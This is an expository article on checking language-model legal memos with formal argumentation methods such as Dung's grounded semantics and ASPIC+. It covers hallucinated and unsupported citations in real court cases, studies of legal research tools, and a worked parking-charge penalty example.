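# Checking language model legal arguments with formal argumentation methods

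## Formal argumentation and three kinds of legal error

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents arguments, and the conflicts between them, in a form a program can evaluate. This program, called an argumentation engine, takes a set of arguments and the attacks between them and computes which arguments are acceptable. Law has long been one of the field's main subjects. It suits formal argumentation because the parties to a legal dispute make arguments that cannot all be right, and a court decides which to accept.

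These older methods may have a new use in checking legal arguments written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models write legal memos and court filings in fluent, orderly prose, but fluency is a poor guide to whether the reasoning holds. Prakken (2024) reviewed several experiments on how language models perform legal reasoning tasks and asked what researchers on computational argument can learn from them. How well argumentation methods can check a model's text depends on which of three kinds of error it contains.

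*Doctrinal conflation* is the treatment of two distinct legal rules or tests as one, often because they share a word. A memo makes this error if it argues that a man on trial for manslaughter has the burden of proof on self-defence and will therefore lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. As Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues explain in *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, "burden of proof" covers two different burdens. In criminal cases the defence usually has only to produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that the defendant did not act in self-defence. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists the ability to select the correct legal framework as a core requirement for an AI system that judges could rely on.

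An *unsupported inference* is a step from premises to conclusion that no available rule or precedent justifies. For example, someone might argue that thieves are punishable and John is not a thief, so John is not punishable. The rule covers only thieves, so John could still be punishable for another crime, such as arson.

A *defeater* is a fact, rule or exception that makes an argument fail when added to it. A *missing defeater* exists in the law or the facts but is absent from the argument under review. Suppose a memo concludes that an offer and an acceptance made a binding contract, but omits that the accepting party was insane at the time, which Dutch and Italian law treat as an exception. A reader who checked each statement supporting that conclusion could find them all true and still accept the wrong answer.

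Most of the methods for catching such errors are older than language models. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) traces the study of AI and law to 1970, when Buchanan and Headrick proposed modelling legal reasoning by computer. By the end of the 1980s, programs such as HYPO, which argued trade secret cases from precedent, could generate arguments for both sides but left the user to choose between them. Methods for choosing came from argumentation logics, which Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, credits to 1987 work by the philosopher John Pollock and the AI researcher Ronald Loui. Dung (1995) set out the general theory in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Many later systems build on that theory, but Carneades, a 2007 system that gives each statement its own standard of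 proof, does not.

### Rules that hold until an exception turns up

Legal rules are defeasible, which means they hold unless an exception applies. For example, killing someone with intent is ordinarily enough for manslaughter, but self-defence is an exception. Santosh and colleagues name three ways in which a rule that appears to apply can be defeated: a special exception, a conflicting rule of higher rank, or a successful argument that the precedent behind the rule differed from the present case.

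One reason not to write every exception into a legal rule is that nobody has the complete list. As Prakken observes, people apply rules in the absence of evidence to the contrary, and the exceptions come to light in argument. Another reason is the burden of proof. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Relating the ANGELIC Methodology to ASPIC+*, distinguish what a claimant has to prove from what a claimant may presuppose until the opponent shows otherwise. For example, a plaintiff suing on a contract has to prove offer and acceptance, but she does not have to prove that the other party was sane, sober and of age before anyone has raised the point. Writing the exceptions into the rule's conditions would remove this distinction.

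In defeasible reasoning, unlike the deductive logic of mathematical proof, new premises can overturn a conclusion that followed from the earlier ones. Prakken illustrates this with a dispute over whether newspapers may publish a report on a politician's health. One speaker argues that information about a person's private life may not be published without that person's consent, so on the facts so far, newspapers may not publish the report. The other replies that the politician is a cabinet minister, that the disease might affect her work, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. The two principles now conflict and there is no reason to prefer either, so the first conclusion no longer stands. The first speaker then adds that the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that in such cases privacy takes priority. This restores the first conclusion, although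 neither speaker has withdrawn a premise.

A checker that tests only deductive validity would therefore miss many errors. For example, if the contract rule is treated as a strict "if offer and acceptance, then contract", the memo about the insane party passes.

### Three ways to attack an argument

Bench-Capon and colleagues open their chapter with a small dispute that contains every kind of attack a checker has to handle. John bought Mary's stolen bicycle. Mary's side argues that she owns it as the original owner, and John's side argues that he owns it as the buyer. Mary's side replies that John was not a *bona fide* buyer (one who bought in good faith) because he paid only €20. John's side answers that he paid €25. Mary's side accepts this figure but argues that €25 is also a reason to think he did not buy in good faith.

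John's claim to own the bicycle *rebuts* Mary's because it attacks her conclusion with an argument for an incompatible one, and hers rebuts his in the same way. The point about good faith *undercuts* John's argument because it attacks the step from premises to conclusion, in this case from buying the bicycle to owning it. It doesn't dispute that John bought the bicycle or establish who owns it. The correction of the price *undermines* the first argument about good faith because it attacks a premise. The correction succeeds but doesn't help John, since the new price supports the same conclusion as the old one.

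The same chapter also formalises the dispute, translating the ordinary text into symbols that a program can evaluate. The formalisation has eleven short sentences, such as "if John is the buyer, John is owner", and the outcome is that Mary owns the bicycle. Even in this short example, the printed list of defeated sentences contains an error. It includes the sentence stating that bad faith blocks the step from buying to owning, although nothing in the set attacks that sentence. The sentence actually defeated is the step itself, "if John is the buyer, John is owner". The error matters little to a human reader, who can see what the result should be, but a program that discarded the bad-faith exception would no longer conclude outright that Mary owns the bicycle.

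### Which arguments survive

Dung ignores the content of arguments and works out who wins only from which arguments attack which. An argumentation framework is a pair AF = (AR, *attacks*), where AR is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments. The pair (B, A) means that B attacks A.

An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S defends it by attacking every one of its attackers. Dung defines a function F that takes any set S and returns all the arguments acceptable with respect to S. The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that F returns unchanged. It is the most cautious set of accepted arguments, and in a finite framework one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly until it adds no new arguments.

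For example, three arguments can form a chain in which C attacks B and B attacks A. Argument A is that there is a contract because there was an offer and an acceptance. Argument B is that the contract rule does not apply because a doctor says the accepting party was insane. Argument C is that the doctor examined the wrong man.

- F(∅) = {C}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it can defend nothing, and only an argument with no attackers gets in. C has none.
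- F({C}) = {A, C}. The only attacker of A is B, and C attacks B, so A now has a defence.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}. B stays out, because nothing in the set attacks C. The set has stopped growing, and it is the grounded extension.

B alone would defeat A. With C present, A is accepted again, and C is said to *reinstate* A. The newspaper dispute followed the same pattern, as do most exchanges of pleadings.

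In the bicycle dispute, Mary argues from original ownership (M), John argues from purchase (J), and a third argument (N) goes from the €25 price to the bad-faith exception. M and J attack each other, and N attacks J. Nothing attacks N, so it enters in the first round. N defends M against J, so M enters in the second. The grounded extension is {M, N}, which means Mary owns the bicycle. Without N, M and J both still have an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the engine accepts nothing. If M is missing too, as it might be in a one-sided memo written for John, nothing attacks J. The engine then accepts J and Mary loses the bicycle, even though the engine computed correctly from the arguments it had.

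Errors come mainly from the input, and sometimes from a mismatch between the cautious standard and the legal one. The computation itself is of little concern. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) compared two independently written engines on 11,400 evaluations, and they agreed on the grounded status of every claim.

When two arguments attack each other and nothing else bears on them, the grounded extension leaves both out. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who is a pacifist if one reasons from his being a Quaker and not a pacifist if one reasons from his being a Republican. Other definitions are less cautious. Preferred extensions, for example, are the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attack and defend all their members, and the Nixon example has two, one for each conclusion. A court, though, must decide the case, and the law breaks ties with the burden of proof.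 Bench-Capon and colleagues work through the contract case with equally strong evidence of insanity and sanity. The insanity argument defeats the contract argument, the insanity and sanity arguments defeat each other, and the grounded extension is empty. The plaintiff therefore has no accepted argument for the contract, but still wins under Dutch and Italian law because the party who claims insanity loses when the evidence is balanced. The fixes that Bench-Capon and colleagues describe need extra information about who must prove what, and to which standard.

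### Building arguments from premises and rules

Dung's framework takes the arguments and attacks as given, which is not enough for checking a memo, since the fault may well lie inside an argument. ASPIC+ is a formal system that builds arguments from premises and rules and then derives the attacks between them. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) presents the system in tutorial form.

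A user of ASPIC+ has to supply premises and rules. Premises are either axioms, which nobody may attack, or ordinary premises, which are open to challenge. Rules are either strict or defeasible. A strict rule, written with →, guarantees its conclusion, as in *bachelor → not married*. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, creates only a presumption, as in *offer, acceptance ⇒ contract*. The user can also name each defeasible rule, which makes it possible to refer to the rule in other arguments and deny that it applies.

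The system builds arguments step by step, starting from the premises, each of which counts as an argument for itself. When it has arguments for all of a rule's conditions, it can apply the rule to form a larger argument for the rule's conclusion. For example, it can use the rule above to build an argument for *contract* from the premises *offer* and *acceptance*. If another rule leads from *contract* to *must pay*, it can extend this argument into one for *must pay*.

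This structure gives the three attacks exact definitions. Argument X undermines Y if X's conclusion is the negation of one of Y's ordinary premises. X rebuts Y if X's conclusion is the negation of any conclusion, intermediate or final, that Y derives by a defeasible rule. X undercuts Y if X's conclusion is that a defeasible rule used in Y does not apply. An opponent cannot rebut or undercut a strict step, because anyone who accepts the conditions of a strict rule has to accept its conclusion. The opponent must instead attack an ordinary premise or a defeasible step that the strict step depends on.

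The system detects an unsupported inference during this construction, before it considers attacks. Given the rule *thief ⇒ punishable* and the premise that John is not a thief, it cannot build an argument for "John is not punishable", because no rule leads to that conclusion. This finding is only as good as the *rule store*, the collection of rules, exceptions and precedents that the checker has in advance. If the store lacks the rule behind a sound step, the checker cannot distinguish that step from an unsound one. People can also disagree about what belongs in the store. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe a 1996 system by Freeman and Farley that accepts the thief inference as a weak argument, which lawyers call *a contrario* reasoning, and specifies how an opponent can attack it.

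Doctrinal conflation is harder to catch, because an engine works only on symbols. Suppose the person formalising the self-defence memo writes *burden* for both of the burdens the law distinguishes. The rule that a party with the burden loses on balanced evidence then applies to the accused, and the engine accepts the bad argument. Suppose instead that the formalisation has separate symbols for the burden to produce evidence and the burden to persuade. The rule about balanced evidence requires the burden to persuade, but the memo has established only the burden to produce, so the system can flag the inference as unsupported. Detection therefore depends on the translation, and a translator who shares the memo's confusion will pass it on undetected.

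To detect a missing defeater, the system needs the exception in its rule store. If the relevant fact is also among the premises, the system can build the counterargument unaided, and the memo's conclusion drops out of the grounded extension. If the fact is absent, a program can still give a warning. Atkinson and Bench-Capon wrote a small program that prints a note beside a conclusion reached by a rule with an exception, warning that the conclusion falls if the exception turns out to be true. Their demonstration uses letters in place of legal facts, so it shows that the warning is easy to produce but gives little evidence of how useful lawyers would find it. It does suggest a modest and sensible job for a checker, which is to give a person the list of exceptions that the memo never discussed.

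### Why some attacks fail

Modgil and Prakken call a successful attack a *defeat*. Whether an attack succeeds can depend on preferences that the user supplies. A rebuttal or an undermining attack fails if the attacking argument is strictly weaker than the part of the argument it attacks. An undercut succeeds regardless of these preferences. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain that someone has to choose between two arguments that rebut each other, whereas an undercut applies an exception, and whoever wrote that exception into the law has already decided that it overrides the rule.

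The preferences can come from the general principles lawyers use to resolve conflicts between laws, which favour the higher authority, the more specific law, or the more recent one. They can also come from precedents. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a way to write a decided case as two defeasible rules, one favouring each side, and a third rule recording which of them took priority.

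Preferences between rules must still be converted into preferences between whole arguments, and there is more than one way to do this. In Modgil and Prakken's example, a professor snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, people who misbehave may be denied access, and professors may not be denied access. Suppose the second rule is the strongest and the first the weakest, and that it is less certain that he snored than that he is a professor. The *last-link* method compares only the final defeasible rule on each side, so the argument for denying him access wins. The *weakest-link* method compares the arguments on all their uncertain elements. The argument for denying him access then loses, because it contains the weakest rule and the less certain premise.

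Last-link and weakest-link give opposite results from the same facts and rules. Some researchers hold that last-link suits legal rules, since the conflict is between the two rules about access, and how firmly snoring counts as misbehaviour does not matter. Weakest-link seems better for reasoning about facts, where doubt at an early step should carry through to the conclusion. Legal memos usually contain both kinds of reasoning. Whoever sets up the engine has to choose between the methods, and this choice is easy to overlook because the text of a memo does not indicate which one is right.

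### Factors, schemes and critical questions

Much legal argument relies on precedent, which the field analyses using *factors*. A factor is a standard fact pattern that favours one side in a given type of claim. In a trade secret case, for example, it favours the plaintiff if the defendant knew the information was confidential, and it favours the defendant if the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations. CATO, a program from the 1990s that taught law students to compare cases, represented each case as a set of factors with an outcome. A *distinction* is a difference between the precedent and the current case that weakens the analogy, such as a factor that favoured the winner in the precedent but is absent from the current case.

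An *argument scheme* is a common pattern of reasoning that comes with a list of questions for testing it. In the best-known example, the argument from expert opinion, a source is an expert in some field and asserts something within that field, so the assertion is plausibly true. Bench-Capon and colleagues also give a legal example, in which a person committed a crime and the crime carries up to a certain number of years in prison, so the person may receive that sentence.

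The questions on the list are called *critical questions*, and each concerns one way an argument of that pattern can fail. For expert opinion, they include whether the source is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree. Expertise in the wrong field undercuts the argument, while testimony from experts who disagree may rebut it. Researchers who formalise schemes in ASPIC+ therefore write the scheme as a defeasible rule and treat each critical question as a pointer to a possible counterargument.

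## Errors in filings and research tools that cite real sources

The best-known failure of language models in law is the invented case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and a federal court in New York sanctioned them in 2023. Such errors are easy to expose, because anyone can look up a citation in a legal database. Errors that pass this check are harder to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that early in 2026 a federal appeals court reprimanded a lawyer for an AI-generated filing with eight faulty citations. Looking up the cases would have exposed only the one that "simply did not exist", and not the seven that were "riddled with factual and legal inaccuracies".

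### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, false statements of law stayed in a brief even after the other side had pointed them out. The case, in the Delaware Court of Chancery, was about the advance payment of legal fees. On January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and made-up legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected brief.

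The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, described the correction in a letter order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026). The lawyer had deleted the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, he still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002, for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have a financial stake aligned with the organisation they serve. (A fiduciary is someone who must act in another's interest, such as a company director.) Will found no such principle in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

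The day after the correction, the lawyer insisted in a letter that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". *Perconti* is real, so checking that it exists would not have caught the error. But under the court's rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions "are warranted by existing law".

*Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026), a commentary for Delaware lawyers, notes that the plaintiffs won on the merits despite the false statements. In November the court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the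 citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

Will had already told the parties in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.* (2025) that some real authorities cited in a motion did not support the propositions they were cited for.

The step from *Perconti* to the principle about fiduciaries is an unsupported inference, and an argumentation engine could detect it only if the rules in its store were correct. If someone reads the decision and records the rule it supports, the engine cannot derive the principle. But if that person, or another language model, copies the rule from the brief's account of *Perconti*, the false principle enters the store as law and the engine builds the argument without flagging an error. This is a realistic way for a checker to fail, because copying the rule takes less work than reading the decision.

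### Research tools that retrieve real documents

Legal publishers hoped to prevent such errors with retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software searches a legal database for documents relevant to the question, then passes them to a language model, which can answer from their text instead of relying on what it learned in training. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations on this basis, and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, made similar claims.

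In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compared three of these products with GPT-4 without retrieval. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance, so that nobody could suspect them of choosing questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on place or time, such as points on which the federal appeals courts disagree. In 22, the user had misunderstood the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers reviewed the answers by hand.

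Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim it was cited for. This definition is stricter than the publishers'. LexisNexis promised only that its *linked citations* would be free of hallucination, which is true as long as the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

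By the stricter definition, the three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searched a smaller collection, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, either declining to answer or citing nothing for its main points.

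These rates are out of date. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but its tests date from the first half of 2024, and by that June LexisNexis had already replaced the version tested. The individual errors are more useful today because they show how an answer built on retrieved documents can still be wrong.

In one of them, Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure as stating that certain deadlines are jurisdictional, which means that a court has no power to hear a late filing, even if the other side never objects. With an ordinary deadline, a party that fails to object in time can lose the right to rely on it. The claim about the deadlines is probably wrong too, since the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that deadlines under a related provision were not jurisdictional. The source is therefore partly invented, but the body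 of rules is real, so a reader who checked only that the rules exist would miss the error.

Lexis+ AI made a subtler mistake on a trial question that the researchers left out of their results. Its answer applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, and relied on that case's description of *Casey*. LexisNexis's own system for tracking how later courts treat a decision gave *Reynolds* a positive mark. The overruling of *Casey* is a missing defeater, and a check on the standing of *Reynolds* alone would not have caught it.

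Magesh and colleagues suggest two reasons why retrieval may not prevent such omissions. Search software mostly looks for similar wording, which is a poor guide to whether a rule's special conditions are met. The model's training data also probably contained far more text about a general rule than about an exception that conflicts with it, so the model may apply the general rule whatever the retrieved documents contain.

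They may also have scored missing defeaters leniently. They counted an answer as correct if everything in it was true, even if it did not fully address the question, so an answer that stated a general rule accurately but left out the exception could pass.

### Errors in single steps of reasoning

A research tool can fail because it finds the wrong law or because it reasons badly from the right law. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave models the relevant rules, precedents and exceptions with each question to isolate the reasoning. They tested five models on 175 multiple-choice questions from a guide to US civil procedure. The strongest models were GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and all five are now several generations old.

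One question concerns Marla, who is in Denver for a two-year course, with unclear plans afterwards. Her domicile, the state the law treats as her home, depends on whether she intends to stay in Denver indefinitely. Many models put her domicile in Montana because the course lasts only two years. The right answer is Denver, since someone with no definite plan to leave counts as intending to stay indefinitely.

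To build their taxonomy, the researchers had people look for flaws in 120 chains of reasoning, about 537 steps in all. They sorted the flawed premises into three groups:

- *Misinterpretation* covers misunderstanding a rule or the situation, leaving out part of the material, applying a rule wrongly or incompletely, and drawing wrong assumptions from the text.
- An *irrelevant premise* may be true, but the answer does not need it.
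- A *factual hallucination* contradicts the facts of the scenario or has no basis in them.

They classified conclusions separately, by whether the answer was right and whether the premises were false or incomplete. This identifies right answers reached through bad reasoning, which an ordinary exam score would hide. They also gave each chain a soundness score based on the share of its premises without errors. The main finding was that the models could not produce error-free reasoning because they misread the context.

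Misinterpretation is too broad a category to show which formal check would help. It can include merging two tests, which misunderstands a rule; leaving out an exception, which applies a rule incompletely; and drawing a wrong assumption from the text, which may be an unsupported inference. Whether a mistake is visible can also depend on how finely someone has divided the argument, as Marla's case shows. If the person formalising it enters "Marla does not intend to stay indefinitely" as a premise, the engine accepts it. If the premise is only that the course lasts two years, the engine needs a rule to get from there to her intention, which exposes the unsupported step.

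Because checking by hand was slow, Mishra and colleagues built an automated judge from GPT-4o and ran it on 875 chains. On the chains that people had already marked, it caught 84% to 91% of the flawed premises, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly faulted 6% to 14% of the sound ones. It had trouble judging whether true premises were sufficient for the conclusion, which is necessary for noticing a missing exception.

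Finally, the researchers added the taxonomy to the models' prompts as feedback. Accuracy rose by at most about 4%, or no more than seven extra right answers out of 175. The gain may be small because a list of common errors does not show where a model's own error is. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were poor at finding mistakes in reasoning but good at correcting them once given the location. If that holds for legal arguments, a formal checker that identifies a specific faulty step could help more than a list of common errors.

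### Whether the authority warrants the claim

The soundness score applies to reasoning from rules that someone has already selected. In practice a lawyer also has to know whether the rule is the right one for the case. Taranukhin and Shwartz, in *Position* (2026), propose to treat legal hallucination as a failure of *warrant*, by which they mean that the authority offered for a claim does not license it in the context at hand. They write the relation as W(c, a, k), where c is a claim, a is an authority (or a note that there is none) and k is the legal context. The relation holds if the authority meets five conditions:

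- It exists.
- It supports the proposition.
- It applies in this context, which includes the jurisdiction, the forum (the court or agency) and the procedural posture (the stage the case has reached and what is being asked for).
- It is current on the date of the analysis.
- It has the status that the answer gives it. A dissenting opinion, for example, must not appear as binding law.

Evaluators would test only *consequential* claims, those whose truth or falsity could plausibly change what the user does.

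In the main example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A "yes" answer could cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who believed the answer might give up on day 31, with about a month left to appeal.

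ASPIC+ handles this kind of missing defeater well. The general rule, *civil judgment ⇒ 30 days*, conflicts with a second rule, *federal agency is a party ⇒ 60 days*, and an exception undercuts the general rule whenever a federal agency is a party. If the rule store contains both rules and the exception, and the premises include that the department is a federal agency, the engine rejects the 30-day answer. If the store contains only the general rule, the engine accepts that answer.

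Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels on six questions, writing both the questions and three answers to each. Every answer passed the checks for a real and relevant source, but five of the six answers that stated a default rule or went along with the question failed the test of warrant. The exception answered a version of the appeal question in which the opponent was a private company, where 30 days is correct. The six refusals to help contained no unwarranted claims, but the pair marked them all down for withholding information that was safe to give. Because Taranukhin and Shwartz designed the questions to provoke these failures and tested no model, the results show only that the labels can separate real citations from warranted claims. They say their case would be weaker if tests on real systems showed that measuring warrant rarely changed the verdict.

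Under the proposal, a lawyer's argument for changing the law can be warranted even if it loses, as long as the text states current law accurately, presents the change as an argument and discloses contrary authority. A checker for briefs must also allow such arguments, or it will flag every novel argument as an unsupported inference.

Warrant relates a single claim to its authority, so errors in combining claims are easier to miss. In the manslaughter memo, one authority may support the claim that the accused has a burden on self-defence, and another the claim that a party with the burden loses on balanced evidence. Both claims look warranted. The evaluator can see the mistake only by also treating the conclusion as a claim and asking what supports it. Taranukhin and Shwartz allow for support by inference, for example from definitions or cross-references, but the evaluator still has to notice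 that "burden" means different things in the two claims.

### Which errors a formal check could find

The table sorts the errors by kind, with the information or check that would expose each one.

| Error | Kind | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A real case cited for a principle it does not contain | Unsupported inference | A rule written from the decision itself |
| A rule from another jurisdiction, or a dissent presented as binding | Unsupported inference | Jurisdiction and status written into the rule's conditions |
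| The 30-day limit applied to a case against a federal agency | Missing defeater | The exception and the fact that triggers it |
| An overruled test stated as current law | Missing defeater | A record of the overruling |
| A deadline called jurisdictional merely because it is a deadline | Doctrinal conflation | Separate symbols for the two kinds of deadline |
| An invented case, paragraph or quotation | None | A lookup in a legal database |
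| A false fact, about the dispute or about a court's history | None | A comparison with the record |
| An irrelevant premise | None | A reader, if it matters at all |

Procedural posture has no row of its own because mistakes about it can lead to any of the three kinds of error. A memo might confuse the standard for dismissing a case with the standard for winning it at trial, use a rule at a stage where it doesn't apply, or overlook an exception that arises only on appeal.

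The errors that fit none of the three kinds mostly concern an argument's premises. In one of their trial questions, Magesh and colleagues asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct the user and added more false information about the case. An engine given "Ginsburg dissented" as a premise would also accept it, unless another premise contradicted it. Irrelevant premises matter less because an engine can leave them unused without affecting the result.

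Overconfidence about unsettled law is a borderline case. A memo that omits a conflicting line of decisions is missing defeaters. If the memo discusses both lines and still calls the question settled, nothing is missing from the argument, but the wording is wrong. An engine could still help here, because the grounded extension would leave out both of two evenly matched arguments, a sign that the question is less settled than the memo states.

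Doctrinal conflation has only one row in the table, but it is not necessarily rare. Mishra and colleagues and Taranukhin and Shwartz have no category for it, and Magesh and colleagues would group it with other incorrect answers. Their figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often models merge two legal tests.

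## The parking charge case: checking one faulty memo step by step

One short memo about a parking charge can contain all three kinds of error. The memo concerns *ParkingEye v Beavis*, one of two appeals on contractual penalties that seven UK Supreme Court judges decided together in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015).

On 15 April 2013, Mr Beavis drove into the free car park at a retail park in Chelmsford and left two hours and 56 minutes later. ParkingEye, which managed the car park, had put up about 20 large signs with a two-hour limit and a charge of £85 for drivers who broke the rules. It asked him for £85, or £50 if he paid within 14 days. He ignored the demand, a reminder and a warning letter, and ParkingEye sued.

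Mr Beavis relied on the penalty rule, under which English courts refuse to enforce a clause that punishes a party for breaking a contract. For a century, lawyers had applied this rule using four tests that Lord Dunedin proposed in *Dunlop*, a 1915 case about tyres. Lawyers usually contrasted a penalty with a *genuine pre-estimate of loss*, an honest attempt to work out in advance what a breach would cost the other side. Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption, who wrote the leading judgment in 2015, thought courts had read the four tests too literally. They held that a clause is a penalty if the burden on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the contract performed.

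ParkingEye won even though it conceded that the £85 charge was not an estimate of its loss. The charge kept spaces free for the shops' customers and paid for running the scheme, and the judges considered both legitimate interests. The majority was six to one, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary. Lord Toulson dissented on the separate ground that the charge was unfair under consumer protection regulations.

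### The memo and its translation

The following memo is a constructed example, written for illustration:

> Mr Beavis overstayed the two-hour limit, and the £85 is payable on that breach. ParkingEye loses nothing when a driver overstays, so the charge exceeds any loss. It is therefore not a genuine pre-estimate of loss, so it is a penalty. Penalties are unenforceable, so Mr Beavis does not have to pay.

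Arguments like this one do reach the people who decide parking disputes. POPLA, which hears appeals against private parking charges in Britain, received 107,202 appeals in the year to October 2025. According to This is The Coast's *Key parking fine rules clarified by appeals body*, POPLA has seen a growing number of appeals written with AI, many of them "highly generalised" and containing misinformation.

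The memo's central mistake also has a basis in reputable sources. In 2013 the code of practice of ParkingEye's trade association required members to base a charge for breach of contract on a "genuine pre-estimate of loss". A writer who found that phrase in the code, or in one of the many decisions applying Lord Dunedin's tests, could easily mistake it for the whole law.

To check the memo in ASPIC+, a person first has to write it as premises and rules. One reasonable translation has two ordinary premises and three rules:

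| Name | Formal version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | *payable on breach* | The £85 is payable on a breach of contract |
| p2 | *exceeds loss* | The £85 is more than any loss ParkingEye could suffer from overstaying |
| r1 | *exceeds loss ⇒ no pre-estimate* | A charge greater than any loss is presumably not a genuine estimate of it |
| r2 | *payable on breach, no pre-estimate ⇒ penalty* | A sum payable on breach that is not a genuine pre-estimate of loss is presumably a penalty |
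| r3 | *penalty → unenforceable* | A penalty is always unenforceable |

The translator already has to make legal judgements. The first rule is defeasible because an honest estimate can turn out too high. The third is strict because English courts have no discretion to enforce a penalty, even in part or when the circumstances seem to justify it.

Because r3 is strict, ParkingEye cannot directly attack the conclusion that the charge is unenforceable. It can only attack an earlier step. ASPIC−, a close relative of ASPIC+, would allow the direct attack. *ABDA-NL* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring arguments of this kind in ordinary language, cites an empirical study that found the ASPIC− approach closer to how people evaluate arguments.

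### First run: the memo alone

The engine builds five arguments from these premises and rules:

- A1 is the premise *payable on breach*.
- A2 is the premise *exceeds loss*.
- A3 applies r1 to A2 and concludes *no pre-estimate*.
- A4 applies r2 to A1 and A3 and concludes *penalty*.
- A5 applies r3 to A4 and concludes *unenforceable*.

No argument attacks any other, so all five enter in the first round, giving F(∅) = {A1, A2, A3, A4, A5}. A second round adds nothing, so this set is the grounded extension. The engine therefore accepts that the charge is unenforceable.

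This result shows very little, because every rule came from the memo. ParkingEye's signs were orange, so if the memo had included a claim that any charge printed on an orange sign is a penalty, and the translator had written it as a rule, the engine would have accepted that too. A run on the memo alone can show whether the memo contradicts itself, but checking whether its steps are good law requires rules from another source.

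### Second run: the exception for a legitimate interest

Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption wrote that a clause which is not a pre-estimate of loss is not for that reason penal, at any rate "without more". This gives the rule store an exception to r2:

- r4: *legitimate interest, in proportion ⇒ not r2*

The conclusion *not r2* means that r2 does not apply. The exception also needs two facts as premises: p3, that ParkingEye had a legitimate interest beyond compensation, and p4, that £85 was proportionate to that interest.

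The engine can now build three more arguments. B1 and B2 are the new premises, and B3 applies r4 to them and concludes *not r2*. B3 undercuts A4, which uses r2, and for the same reason it undercuts A5, which contains A4. The computation runs as follows:

- F(∅) = {A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3}. These six have no attackers.
- Applying F to this set returns it unchanged. A4 and A5 stay out because nothing attacks B3.

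The engine no longer accepts the memo's conclusion, but it still accepts A3, that the £85 is not a genuine pre-estimate of loss. It rejects only the step from A3 to *penalty*. ParkingEye took the same position in court.

*ABDA-NL* explains the grounded extension as a discussion, which lets a lawyer understand this result without following the function F. The proponent can be sure of winning exactly when the argument under discussion is in the extension. Here, the proponent opens by asserting that the charge has to be unenforceable. The opponent replies that the exception can apply. The proponent loses because they have no argument against the exception.

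#### Why the exception is an undercut

The exception removes the memo's reason for calling the charge a penalty, but it does not show that the charge is not a penalty. The court went further and concluded that the charge was not a penalty. A translator could therefore write the exception as a competing rule, *legitimate interest, in proportion ⇒ not penalty*, which rebuts the memo's argument instead of undercutting it. The two arguments then attack each other, and without a preference between them the engine accepts neither. The result would be worse if someone ranked the old rule above the new one because Lord Dunedin's tests had acquired what the judges called the status of "a quasi-statutory code". The engine would then accept the memo's conclusion again.

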